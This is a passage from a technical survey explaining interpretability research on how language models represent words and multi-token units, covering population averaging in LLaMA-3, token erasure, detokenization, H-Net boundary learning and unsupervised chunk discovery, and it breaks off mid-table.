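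For a new vector (1.1, 0.3, −0.4, −5.0), the squared differences from the mean on neurons 1 to 3 are 0.01 each, and their sum divided by four is 0.0075. The vector lies inside the ball, and the extreme value of neuron 4 doesn't matter. A second vector, (1.3, 0.2, −0.5, 1.0), matches the mean exactly on three neurons but differs by 0.3 on neuron 1. That gives 0.0225, which exceeds the radius, so the detector rejects it. If the word did occur there, the detector has missed it.

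Wu and colleagues justify the averaging with the strong law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent observations converges to the true mean. This makes the average stable, but individual occurrences can still be far from it. Suppose a neuron has the value 2 when a word appears in one kind of sentence and −2 in another. Its average is about 0, a value it never takes. A tolerance well below 2 removes the neuron, and a tolerance large enough to keep it produces a ball covering everything between the two values. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that PA may detect a word less well if the network has several chunks for it in different contexts.

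### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance determines which neurons remain, and no value is obvious in advance. Wu and colleagues therefore try 40 values, starting at 2 and making each one 20% smaller than the last, down to about 0.0003. They look for the value with the highest true positive rate and the lowest false positive rate on the training text.

The radius equals the largest deviation among the training occurrences, so all of these occurrences lie inside the ball and the training true positive rate is 100% at every tolerance. The choice of tolerance therefore depends only on the false positives.

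Suppose the text in the toy example contains three other words, with vectors (0.1, 0.2, −0.5, 1.0), (1.0, 1.4, −0.5, 0.0) and (−2.0, 0.9, 0.8, 1.5). The 40 tolerances then fall into four groups.

| Tolerance | Neurons kept | Radius | Occurrences caught | Other words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.015 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 1.6 down to 0.21 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.015 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
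| 0.17 down to 0.11 | 2, 3 | 0.005 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.09 and below | none | 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A loose tolerance keeps the erratic neuron 4, which increases the radius. A tight one removes neuron 1, the only neuron that separates the word from the first of the three other vectors. In the last row, no neurons remain, so every distance is zero and the formula flags every vector. The best tolerance is somewhere in between, so it is useful to search for it.

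In a short training text, many tolerances may produce no false positives. They would tie in the search but could still give different results on new text because they use different neurons.

The 100% rate on the training text also doesn't carry over to new text. If the centre and the neurons were fixed in advance, and a new occurrence varied in the same way as the n training occurrences, each of the n + 1 occurrences would be equally likely to be the farthest from the centre. The new one would therefore fall outside the ball with probability 1/(n + 1), which is one in 15 for a word with 14 training examples and one in five for a word with four. The real miss rate should be somewhat higher, because PA fits the centre and the neurons to the training occurrences.

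### Steady neurons and distinctive neurons

PA selects neurons whose values are steady at the word, without checking whether they behave differently elsewhere. A neuron with the same value at every token in the text would therefore pass for "cheese" and for any other word. A neuron that ranged from 4 to 10 at "cheese" and stayed near zero everywhere else would separate the word perfectly, but PA would reject it at all 40 tolerances, because at least one occurrence of the word would lie 3 or more from the mean.

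Neurons that vary little but are uninformative can also make informative ones harder to detect. Suppose one neuron differs by 1 between "cheese" and all other words, while 3,000 others have the same average for every word and fluctuate randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared differences of the 3,000 neurons add up to about 30, and this total varies by about 0.8 from token to token. With 14 occurrences of "cheese", the largest total will typically be about 31.3, so the ball has to extend that far to include them all. The informative neuron adds 1 to the total for other words, which brings their average to about 31, so roughly two-thirds of them would also fall inside the ball.

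In LLaMA-3, many neurons probably differ a little between words, so the problem is less severe in practice. PA does take other words into account when it searches over tolerances, because the search penalises false positives. But the search can only enlarge or shrink the whole set of neurons, not select the useful ones, so the number of neurons in a chunk is a poor estimate of how many represent the word.

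PA is closely related to a probe. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖h_C − m_C‖² = ‖h_C‖² − 2 m_C·h_C + ‖m_C‖²

where m_C·h_C is the sum of the neurons' values, each multiplied by its mean at the word. The last term is constant. If the first term also varies little from token to token, the detector flags a vector whenever m_C·h_C exceeds some cut-off. That is a linear probe whose weights are the mean activities. An ordinary probe instead learns its weights by comparing occurrences with non-occurrences, so it can give a large weight to a neuron that separates them and none to a neuron that doesn't.

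### Testing "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake"

Before applying PA, Wu and colleagues plotted the activations of the first 50 neurons in each layer of LLaMA-3 for two occurrences of "cheese" that the tokenizer had split differently. The two patterns resembled each other more than either resembled the pattern for "ingredient". The 50 neurons are about 1% of the 4,096 in a layer, and the researchers did not select them for their behaviour.

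For the main test, Wu and colleagues learned chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" from one passage and tried to detect the same words in another. They print both passages, each a little over 300 words long, so the occurrences are easy to count.

| Word | Occurrences in the training passage | Occurrences in the test passage |
|---|---|---|
| cheese (on its own) | 14 | 12 |
| cake (on its own) | 15 | 14 |
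| cheesecake | 22 | 21 |

They report high true positive rates and low false positive rates in every layer, and chunks distinct from one another. Detection worked better in earlier layers than in later ones. They plot the rates across layers but don't give the numbers in the text, so we cannot calculate how many of the 12 occurrences of "cheese" a given layer missed. Each miss lowers the true positive rate by about eight percentage points.

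The choice of words makes the test harder because a detector for "cake" has to ignore 21 instances of "cheesecake", which has a similar meaning and ends in the same letters. If the tokenizer splits "cheesecake" so that its last token is also "cake", the model starts from the same vector for both and can only tell them apart by using the preceding tokens.

In other respects the test is easy, because the two passages are similar essays on the same dessert. Both call the combination "a match made in heaven" and list chocolate cake and vanilla cake. Neither uses "cheese" in an unrelated sense, as when a photographer asks people to say it. Success here shows that the average from one essay works on a similar one, but a detector learned from recipes might still fail on a joke or a court report.

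The labels also limit what the test can show about concepts, because they mark spellings. If the chunk for "cheese" also contained the vectors for "cheddar" and "brie", this would be evidence that the chunk represents a kind of food, but the test would count both words as false positives. A unit that recognises only the word "cheese" would be expected to get a perfect score.

### What is already present at the input

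Wu and colleagues recorded 33 vectors per token, one for each of LLaMA-3's 32 layers and one for layer 0, the input layer. Layer 0 contains only the token's stored vector, which is the same at every occurrence, so detection there is usually perfect, as they note.

Each layer of a transformer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, so the stored vector for "cheese" is still part of the sum in layer 20, along with everything the model has added from the context. A detector can therefore succeed there even if the model has done nothing with the idea of cheese.

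PA's decline in later layers is consistent with this account. Wu and colleagues suggest that later layers do extra processing to distinguish contexts, which would spread the vectors for one word further apart. If so, PA works best in the layers where the input has been processed least. The detection results would then support the weak reading of the reflection hypothesis, that similar inputs evoke similar states, but provide little evidence for the strong reading.

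A more demanding test would separate the word from the concept. One could learn the chunk from sentences with the word "cheese" and test it on sentences that describe cheese without naming it, or on the French word *fromage*. Detection could not succeed at layer 0 in either case, so success in a later layer would have to come from the model's processing.

### Population averaging against single SAE features

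Wu and colleagues also compared PA with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) already trained on LLaMA-3 by the research group EleutherAI. For each word, they took the SAE features most active in connection with it, set an activation threshold for each feature on the training passage, and applied it to the test passage. PA detected the words better overall. On their conference slides, they claim better detection than "the best SAE latents" (this report calls latents features). They present this comparison as curves, too.

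PA had more flexibility in this comparison than the SAE features. It fits a mean for each neuron, can combine thousands of neurons, and uses the labels to choose the tolerance. Each SAE feature is a single number with a single threshold. Training had also fixed the SAE features beforehand, without labels or any reward for detecting the word "cheese".

The method of choosing a feature also matters. Suppose feature A has a strength of about 10 at "cheese" and 9 at every other word, while feature B has a strength of 3 at "cheese" and zero elsewhere. A researcher who picks the more active feature gets A, although B is the better detector. Picking the feature with the fewest errors on the training passage would avoid this. An SAE may also divide one word among several features, such as one for "Cheese" at the start of a sentence and another for "cheese" in the middle. No single feature could then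 detect every occurrence.

If an SAE reconstructs the activation vectors accurately, its features together contain nearly all the information in the original neurons, so a detector that combined many features could do almost as well as one that used the neurons directly. The result is therefore evidence that using many numbers to detect a word works better than using one, but it doesn't show whether chunks or SAE features are the better units.

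Wu and colleagues do not report results for a simple probe, which would have been a closer comparison because it uses the same neurons and labels as PA. With only 14 positive examples and 4,096 neurons, a probe can easily fit accidental details of the training passage, so PA might have an advantage when examples are scarce. Training both on 5, 50 and 500 occurrences would test this.

### The hundred commonest words

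To test whether PA works on topics other than dessert, Wu and colleagues applied it to the 100 most frequent words in English. In the first paper, they learned the chunks from an essay on friendship and human connection and tested them on an essay about choices and purpose. These essays have less in common than the two about cheesecake, although both are general reflections on life in a similar style.

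One essay provides little data for learning chunks for 100 words. "He" and "she" usually appear on lists of the most common English words, but neither occurs in the training essay, and PA cannot learn a chunk for a word without examples. "People", however, occurs about 20 times.

Wu and colleagues observe that words with specific meanings were generally easier to detect than prepositions. They suggest that the network creates many chunks for one preposition to distinguish its contexts, in which case the average would represent none of those chunks well. This is plausible, since "in" means different things in "in March", "in London" and "in love".

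The method itself could produce the same pattern. Prepositions are among the most frequent words, and PA keeps a neuron only if it stays within the tolerance at every occurrence. Each additional occurrence is another chance for an unusual value to remove a neuron or stretch the radius. Frequent words would then have larger balls or fewer neurons, and more false positives, even if their vectors varied no more than those of other words. Learning every chunk from the same number of occurrences would separate the two explanations.

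In the later paper, Wu and colleagues repeated the test on three other models. T5 has one network that encodes a text and a second that writes the output. RWKV is a recurrent network and Mamba is a state-space model, and both carry a memory of fixed size from token to token. The versions they used are small. RWKV has 169 million parameters (adjustable weights) and Mamba has 130 million, against LLaMA-3's eight billion. They describe detection as reliable in all four models and plot the average over the 100 words, which can hide a group of words that PA detects badly, such as the prepositions in the first paper.

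All four models begin by replacing each token with a stored vector, so each has the identity of the current word from the start. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for the reflection hypothesis than their different designs might suggest. The designs differ in how they move information between positions, so detecting a word at a later position is a better test of what they have in common.

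### Words just read and words to come

Wu and colleagues tried this too, by shifting the positions at which they collect the vectors. In the sentence "She bought cheese for lunch", the vectors at "for" and "lunch" could contain a memory of "cheese" one and two tokens back. The vectors at "bought" and "She" could contain a prediction of it one and two tokens ahead. PA itself stays the same: it averages the vectors at the shifted positions, selects steady neurons and sets a radius. (The first paper's description of the shifts appears to swap memory and prediction, but a model that reads from left to right cannot remember a word before reaching it.)

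Wu and colleagues report that different groups of neurons represent "cheese" as a memory, as the current word and as a prediction. The memory involves far fewer neurons than the current word, and the prediction involves the fewest. Information about context is present mainly in the later layers. For the 100 common words, they also found chunks that carry information up to two tokens before and after the word.

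The steadiness rule could explain much of the difference in the number of neurons. At the current word, the token is always "cheese". One position later, it may be "is", "and" or "with", each of which has its own stored vector. Many neurons will vary with the token, exceed the tolerance and drop out of C, so the count would be lower even if the model had copied the memory of "cheese" into every neuron. The researchers also choose the tolerance separately for each case, which can change the count.

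Layer 0 serves as a baseline for the shifted positions because its vector at "for" is the same whatever came before, and so contains no memory of earlier words. A detector can still score better than chance there by using word order. For example, in the training passage on cheesecake, six of the 14 occurrences of "cheese" are in the phrase "cheese and cake", so recognising "cake" is a fair way to guess that "cheese" came two words earlier. Only the improvement from layer 0 to later layers can therefore count as memory.

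Prediction is also limited because the text before a word rarely determines that word. After "the rich taste of", the next word could be "cheese", "cake" or something else, and the vector at "of" can contain at most the model's expectations. High accuracy would mean that the next word was easy to guess, as it often is in a repetitive essay about one dessert. A more informative test would be whether the vector falls inside the chunk for "cheese" whenever the model gives "cheese" a high probability, whichever word follows.

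T5 needs separate treatment because its encoder reads the whole text at once, in both directions. If the vectors came from the encoder, a chunk that appears to predict the next word may simply reflect a word the encoder has already read.

### Inserting a word

Detecting a pattern cannot show that the model uses it, so Wu and colleagues also altered LLaMA-3's activity. To graft the chunk for "cheese", they gave the model a prompt, chose one token position, and overwrote the neurons in C with their mean values at that word. The other neurons kept their values, and the model then continued the text.

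The slides by Wu and colleagues show sample outputs for the prompt "Hello, how are you doing?" Without a graft, the model introduces itself as a passionate young law student who loves art and literature. With the chunk for "cake", it writes that sweetness is the first thing the word brings to mind, although not all cakes are sweet. One output for the other chunk begins "Yes, I am talking about cheese."

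A few samples are not enough to show how often grafting works. The slides also contain a larger test, labelled N = 100, from which Wu and colleagues conclude that grafting steers the model towards many target concepts with several types of query. They present the result as a plot, without giving numbers in the text. The success rate would also depend on how success is defined, since it is much easier to make the model mention cheese once than to make it write a paragraph about cheese.

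The fluent, on-topic continuations suggest that the grafted average kept what the model needs to write about cheese, and that the differences between individual contexts are not essential for this. As with the cluster centres in the 12-neuron network, averaging could have removed something the model needs.

The effect is less surprising if we compare it with typing the word. In layer 0, the mean for a word that is always the same token equals that token's stored vector, so overwriting all the neurons would have the same effect as replacing a token of the prompt with "cheese". In later layers, the graft replaces only some of the neurons and averaging over contexts has blurred the pattern, but it may still work mostly as an inserted word. A model given a greeting that ends in "cheese" would probably write about cheese too. If typing the word has the same effect as the graft, the experiment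 shows that the chunk can stand in for the word. To support a claim about a broader concept, the graft would have to produce outputs that the typed word does not.

A graft also changes some neurons in a chunk more than others. In the toy example, C contains neurons 1 to 3, with means of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. If the current vector is (−0.2, 0.2, −0.4, 2.0), the graft changes it to (1.0, 0.2, −0.5, 2.0). This moves neuron 1 by 1.2 and neuron 3 by 0.1, and leaves neuron 2 unchanged. Neurons that have the same value everywhere contribute nothing, so a small part of a large chunk may be responsible for the whole effect. Grafting successively smaller sets of neurons would identify that part.

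### Removing a word

In the opposite experiment, Wu and colleagues freeze a chunk by setting all the neurons in C to zero. They use prompts that lead towards the word and check whether the model still writes it. They report that freezing "can" cause the model to avoid the word, and illustrate this with sample texts but give no success rate.

Zero is a convenient but often unnatural value for a neuron. Suppose a neuron averages 5.0 on ordinary text and 5.2 at "cheese". Only the difference of 0.2 is specific to the word, but freezing the neuron at zero lowers it by 5.2, 26 times as much. PA readily includes such neurons because it doesn't check whether they differ elsewhere. Setting thousands of them to zero could disturb the model's output in many ways, possibly including the loss of the word "cheese". Setting each neuron to its average over ordinary text would remove what is specific to the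 word and leave the rest nearly intact.

There is also a tension with Wu and colleagues' finding that memory and prediction involve different groups of neurons. PA learns the chunk for "cheese" at positions where the model has just read the word, but to write "cheese", the model must predict it at the position before. Freezing the neurons for the current word should therefore have a limited direct effect on whether the model writes it, unless the two groups overlap or the prompt already mentions cheese.

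General damage to the model could also explain the effect. Freezing the same number of neurons from the chunk for an unrelated word, such as "people", would help test this. If the model still avoided "cheese", the effect would not be specific to the "cheese" chunk.

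## Words and names spread over several tokens

Language models usually receive common words as single tokens, but rarer words and most names as several. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, none of which means north or east. It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. "Neil Young" consists of familiar words, but neither word alone identifies the singer. Models still handle such words and names with little trouble, so they must somehow treat the pieces as one unit.

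Researchers call this joining of pieces *detokenization*, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues. Much of the later research builds on two studies from 2024, which appeared before the papers by Wu and colleagues. Both studies started from the puzzle about tokenizers rather than the psychology of chunking.

### What the last token loses

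A model that processes text from left to right cannot identify the word "northeastern" until it reaches the last token, *astern*. Earlier research on factual recall had found that information about a subject, such as the Space Needle, accumulates at the subject's last token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested whether that position also stores information about the tokens before it. They trained linear probes on activations from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe uses the activation vector at one layer to predict the token at one fixed offset, and the offsets range from three positions back to one position ahead.

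Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on prompts about well-documented subjects, keeping only those that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b). At the last token of a subject, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. At the end of "Star Wars", for example, the probes could no longer recover *Star* or even *Wars*. Accuracy did not drop this way for tokens outside the subjects. They call the effect *token erasure*, and they also found it at the last tokens of multi-token words and names in Wikipedia articles. For single-token subjects, the probes still recovered the previous token nearly 100% of the time, as expected if the loss comes from joining pieces.

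The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of names. If the probes had been trained on too few names, they should have failed there too.

The loss at *astern* cannot be a response to the space that follows, because the model has not yet processed the next token, which could still turn the word into "northeasterner". Either the model detects a complete item, or it responds to the token as a typical ending, like *ing*. Comparing the same token at the end and in the middle of words would distinguish these explanations.

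### Cutting a document by its losses

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any sequence of tokens. For a sequence of n tokens that runs from position p to position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

where the sum runs over every position t in the sequence and over i = −1 and −2, the two tokens before t. The quantity δ(t, i) measures forgetting. It is the probability that the probe at layer 1 gives to the correct token at position t + i, minus the same probability at layer 9. A term counts as positive if the forgotten token lies inside the sequence and negative if it lies before the start.

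In "to Calgary", the name is split into the tokens *Cal*, *g* and *ary*. Suppose that the vector at *ary* loses 0.6 for *ary* itself, 0.7 for *g* and 0.5 for *Cal*, that the vector at *g* loses 0.2 for *Cal*, and that every other loss is zero.

| Candidate | Sum of the terms | Divided by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal, g, ary | 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.0 | 7 | 0.29 |
| to, Cal, g, ary | 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.0 | 9 | 0.22 |
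| g, ary | 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Cal, g | 0.2 | 5 | 0.04 |

The whole name gets the highest score, because a candidate that starts too late is penalized for the forgotten tokens it leaves out, and one that starts too early has its score divided by a larger number.

To segment a document, the algorithm scores every possible sequence of tokens in it, or 125,250 sequences for a 500-token document. It then accepts sequences from the highest score down, skipping any that overlap one already accepted. Single tokens fill the remaining gaps. In an article about the pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring sequences included "dramatic", "twists" and "low bass".

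Population averaging required the end position of each occurrence of "cheesecake" in advance. This algorithm returns a start and an end for every unit without a list of words. The probes need labels, but these are just the tokens of the text.

### How many of the pieces are words or names

Feucht and colleagues applied the algorithm to 500 Wikipedia articles and 500 documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They kept every multi-token sequence that the algorithm returned more than once and checked how many were words or named entities.

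| Model | Sequences from Wikipedia | Words or names among them | The same share for the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 1,808 | 44.9% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8b | 892 | 5% | 3% |

The algorithm also missed nearly all the multi-token words in the Wikipedia articles, recovering 1.6% of them for Llama-2-7b and about 0.1% for Llama-3-8b. Requiring a sequence to appear twice probably accounts for part of this, because many rare words occur only once in 500 articles. When Feucht and colleagues measured the loss up to layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead of layer 9, the share of sequences that were words changed little, but the share of words recovered fell to 0.2% or 0.3%.

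Llama-3-8b has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary as Llama-2-7b, so it splits fewer words into several tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that its larger units are therefore expressions such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". But some of its best-scoring sequences fit this idea badly. "An unincorpor" stops in the middle of a word, and "ate women's football" appears to start in one. The list for Llama-2-7b has similar fragments, such as "enn State", alongside complete names like "North Dakota" and "Mediterranean".

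Feucht and colleagues point out that there is no authoritative list of a model's units, so a strange sequence may be a real unit or the result of a flaw in the score. The 44.9% is also hard to judge without a baseline, since repeated sequences picked at random would include some words and names. The erasure is well supported, but the segmentation based on it is still crude.

### Reading the whole word from its last token

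If information about a word's individual tokens fades, something else should replace it. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of the whole word at the same position.

They first tested whether Llama-2-7b distinguishes words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens among the words, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. A classifier labelled each last-token vector by its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words it was only 61%, so the distinction depends mostly on having the complete word. This control is imperfect because a three-token nonword contains two odd joins between tokens by its last token, but only one by the token before.

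Next they split words that normally form a single token, such as "cats" into *ca* and *ts*, and compared the vector at the last piece with the stored input vectors of all tokens. In layer 15 of Llama-2-7b, the nearest stored vector was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases. When they introduced spelling mistakes instead of splitting the words cleanly, the figure was about 40%.

This result supports the reflection hypothesis better than the detection of "cheese" in LLaMA-3 did. The input vector for *ts* contains no information about cats, so the match must come from the model's own processing. The recurring state represents a word that the model received in an unfamiliar form.

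Words that always take several tokens have no stored vector for comparison, so Kaplan and colleagues used the model itself to decode them. They took the vector at the word's last token and inserted it at the input of a prompt for repeating a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the correct word in up to 64% of cases. Most words that could be decoded became readable after three to five layers, though some took up to 15. About 23% of the words could not be decoded from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's *inner lexicon* lacks these words, but the vectors could also represent them in a form that the model cannot read at its input.

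In this experiment, the model can spell out "unhappiness" from a single vector taken at a depth where the probes of Feucht and colleagues have trouble finding the tokens. The spelling is therefore often recoverable, but in a form that a linear probe for neighbouring tokens does not detect. This makes "erasure" a more accurate description of the drop in probe accuracy than of what happens to the information in the model.

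Kaplan and colleagues supplied the position where each word ended, so this method does not find boundaries as the erasure algorithm does. Unlike averaging, it needs only one occurrence of a word to obtain a vector and check which word the vector represents.

### How the pieces are joined

A transformer layer has two main parts. *Attention* brings in information from earlier positions, and a *feedforward* network then processes each position on its own. Kaplan and colleagues found that in the early layers, the last token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first token, more than a single-token word attends to the token before it. In later layers, it attends to the first token less. They proposed that attention gathers information from the word's tokens and that feedforward layers then retrieve the stored word.

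To test the retrieval step, they split words such as "eating" into *eat* and *ing* and deleted the few feedforward outputs that matched the whole word. The share of words they could read from the last token fell from 85% to 18%, whereas deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect. When they split country names in a task about capital cities, deleting the matching outputs lowered accuracy from 88% to 41%, while random deletions lowered it to 74%.

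Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, confirmed the two steps and located them more precisely. They gave Llama-2-7b the same word whole and in two pieces, then measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors near the end of the network. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into *po* + *or*, but only 0.48 for "error", split into *err* + *or*.

They then copied parts of the calculation from successful splits into failed ones. When the two words shared their last piece, copying the attention output at layer 1 (the network's second layer) closed 53% of the gap. When they shared the first piece, copying the attention output closed almost none of it, but copying the feedforward output closed 53%. Attention thus supplies the earlier piece, and the feedforward network combines it with the current one.

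All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested showed both steps. The joining took one to five layers in models whose attention uses rotary encoding, a common way of representing the distance between tokens. It took five to ten layers in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position.

When a model fails to join the tokens of a word, it can treat a later token as the start of a new word. If "advanced" is split into *ad* + *vanced*, the model predicts continuations such as "technology", as it would after "advanced". If the split is *advance* + *d*, it predicts *raft* and *iet*, as if the *d* had started "draft" or "diet".

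Busigin and Pinter dispute the idea that the feedforward network looks words up in a table. When they multiplied its output by factors from 0 to 4, the similarity changed smoothly, without the step they would expect from a lookup. But this scales the output after any lookup has taken place. Halving a retrieved vector would halve its contribution, so the similarity could still change smoothly. Varying the network's input gradually would be a more direct test. Kaplan and colleagues had described the lexicon as "soft", with several vectors contributing to one word, so the two accounts differ less than they appear to.

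The 2026 experiments by Busigin and Pinter also leave out rare words and names such as "Neil Young", which motivated the research. The experiments need a single-token version of each word as a reference, and these words and names have none.

### Smaller units and new tokens

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, found that models also form units smaller than a word. They applied the decoding test to every run of tokens within a word. For example, the name "Layla" is split into the tokens *L*, *ay* and *la*. The model's vector at *ay* can be decoded as "Lay" in the first layer, and its vector at *la* as "Layla" in the fifth. The same progression from shorter to longer beginnings of a word appeared in several languages. This resembles discrete sequence chunking, where units also grow by merging, except that here the merging happens from layer to layer inside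 the model.

Kaplan and colleagues used the fused vectors to add new tokens to Llama-2-7b. For each word the model could repeat, they took the vector from the earliest layer where repetition worked and mapped it to the spaces of input and output vectors. They fitted the maps on existing tokens, then briefly trained the new entries while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

| Text | Original model | New tokens from fused vectors | New tokens from averaged pieces |
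|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

The figures give the accuracy of next-token prediction. With fused vectors, accuracy barely fell, and the model had 10.5% to 14.5% fewer tokens to process across the three text collections tested. The last column comes from averaging the stored vectors of a word's pieces, which works much worse. The fused-vector result is stronger evidence that the model uses these vectors than a few sample continuations after a graft, because the model still predicted well when they replaced the original tokens throughout the test text.

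Mehta and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 languages. Reducing the token count matters most for languages such as Odia, which needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content in the model they studied. Choosing new tokens by decoding them from the model balanced accuracy and token count better than merging the most frequent pairs.

### Copying a word or its spelling

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) traces how models use the finished units. Some attention heads, which are separate parts of an attention layer, attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word. Other heads copy one token at a time. The whole-word heads matter for translation, while the token heads matter for repeating nonsense. When the researchers disabled the token heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

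*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports a similar split for names. The researchers blocked attention to a name from the surrounding words, but not from the position where the model writes its answer. The model then often gave another form of the same name instead of the exact tokens. Both results suggest that models can use a word as a unit separately from its spelling, and the first shows that the end of the word has a special role.

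Newer methods both read activations and intervene on them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives a direction in activation space for each candidate concept, including concepts that span several tokens. It uses the same direction to label a state and to replace it, so every label comes with a prediction about the model's behaviour.

### Networks that place their own boundaries

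All these studies look for boundaries in networks that received ready-made tokens. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) built *H-Net*, a network that sets the boundaries itself, and described it in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*. It starts from bytes, one for each English letter. They took the word "chunking" from cognitive psychology, but they aimed to replace the tokenizer.

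A small encoder first turns every byte into a vector x_t. Two learned matrices then produce q_t = W_q x_t and k_t = W_k x_t, and the boundary probability is

p_t = ½ (1 − q_t·k_{t−1} / (‖q_t‖ ‖k_{t−1}‖))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the current vector and the previous one. The network places a boundary when p_t is at least 0.5, which means the angle is at least 90 degrees.

Suppose the bytes *a*, *t* and a space have vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−4, 3), and both matrices leave vectors unchanged.

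1. From *a* to *t*, the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and p is 0.02. There is no boundary.
2. From *t* to the space, the products add up to −16 + 9 = −7. The cosine is −0.28 and p is 0.64, so a new chunk starts at the space.

The large main network receives only the vectors at boundaries, and a decoder spreads its results back over the bytes. Training rewards good prediction of the next byte, and a second term in the objective pushes the share of boundaries towards a chosen target, because the network might otherwise mark almost every byte or almost none. The researchers therefore largely determine how many boundaries there are, though the network learns where to place them. With a target of one boundary per six bytes, the smaller of two English versions settled at one per 4.8.

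In English, the H-Net with one level of chunking learned to place most boundaries at spaces, which already mark word boundaries in the text. At the smaller size, it predicted text as well as a version that always cuts at spaces (both scored 0.755 bits per byte, where lower is better).

Chinese is a better test because it has no spaces between words. On Chinese text, a two-level H-Net needed 0.703 bits per byte, compared with 0.748 for the version that cuts at space-like bytes. In English, the two-level network of the same size led by only 0.011, so the extra level alone probably does not explain the gain in Chinese. In printed examples, the two-level network's second level groups words into phrases like "such as" and "the backbone".

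Like the erasure algorithm, the H-Net finds boundaries without a supplied list of words. Its main network works only with the chunks it receives, so they affect the output by design. But the H-Net learns boundaries that help a network built for chunking, and an ordinary language model may organise the same text differently.

### Scores against hand-marked boundaries

Comparing a segmentation with known boundaries requires both precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of proposed boundaries that are real, while *recall*, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real boundaries that the method proposes. Their harmonic mean is called F1.

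Suppose a method cuts "the old cheese shop" into "the", "old" and "cheese shop". It finds two of the three word boundaries and proposes no false ones, so its precision is 100%, its recall 67% and its F1 80%. If we count whole words instead, only two of its three units are correct, and it finds two of the four words. Boundary scores therefore can't be compared with the 44.9% from Feucht and colleagues, who counted complete items.

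In *H-NET++*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025) adapted the H-Net to Persian, where one word often combines several *morphemes*, the smallest meaningful parts of words. For example, the word for "my books" has a stem, a plural marker and a possessive ending. They tested the networks on 2,000 sentences with hand-marked morpheme boundaries.

| Network | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
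| H-Net++ | 76.3% | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| H-Net | 71.2% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| MegaByte (fixed-length chunks) | 35.4% | 27.8% | 31.2% |

The training objective of H-Net++ includes a term that rewards agreement with a rule-based analyser of Persian morphemes, although Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama say that the model learned these boundaries without explicit supervision. They report that prediction gets slightly worse without this term, but give no boundary score for that version. The original H-Net's 68.4% is therefore the better estimate of what a network can find without such supervision. H-Net++ also replaces the cosine formula with a component that reads in both directions, so it can use later letters to place a boundary.

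Writers of Persian often put an invisible character between the parts of a word, and H-Net++ has a special input vector for it. Some boundaries are therefore already marked in the input, as they are by spaces in English. Separate scores for marked and unmarked boundaries would show how well the network finds boundaries without this help.

MegaByte's score seems inconsistent with its reported chunk size. Its recall and precision imply that it proposes about 0.8 boundaries for every real one, but Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama describe its chunks as 256 bytes long, many times the length of a Persian word. The score is therefore a doubtful baseline for the other two networks.

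Without further training, H-Net++ reached an F1 of 68.2% on Dari, a close relative of Persian, but only 38.9% on Turkish. Much of what it had learned was therefore specific to Persian. Within Persian, it did worst on clitics, short elements that attach to a neighbouring word. Human annotators agreed on only 82% of clitic boundaries, so the correct answer is sometimes uncertain.

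## Parts of speech and phrases found without labels

A pattern of network activity shared by "handsome" and "clever" would be better evidence for a concept than a pattern for the word "cheese", because the two words look different but are both adjectives. To find such a pattern with population averaging, a researcher would first have to mark every adjective in the text. Wu and colleagues instead used unsupervised chunk discovery (UCD) to extract patterns, then compared them with grammar.

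### Clustering by angle

UCD learns a dictionary of K entries, D₁ to D_K. Each entry is a list of d numbers, like the activation vectors themselves. For M activation vectors x₁ to x_M, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

L = −(1/M) Σ max cos(D_k, x_m)

The sum runs over all the vectors and the maximum over all the entries, and cos(D, x) = D·x / (‖D‖ ‖x‖) is the cosine of the angle between D and x. The goal is to maximize the average cosine between each vector and the entry closest to it in direction.

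Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has two entries, A = (1, 0) and B = (3, 4).

| Activation vector | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
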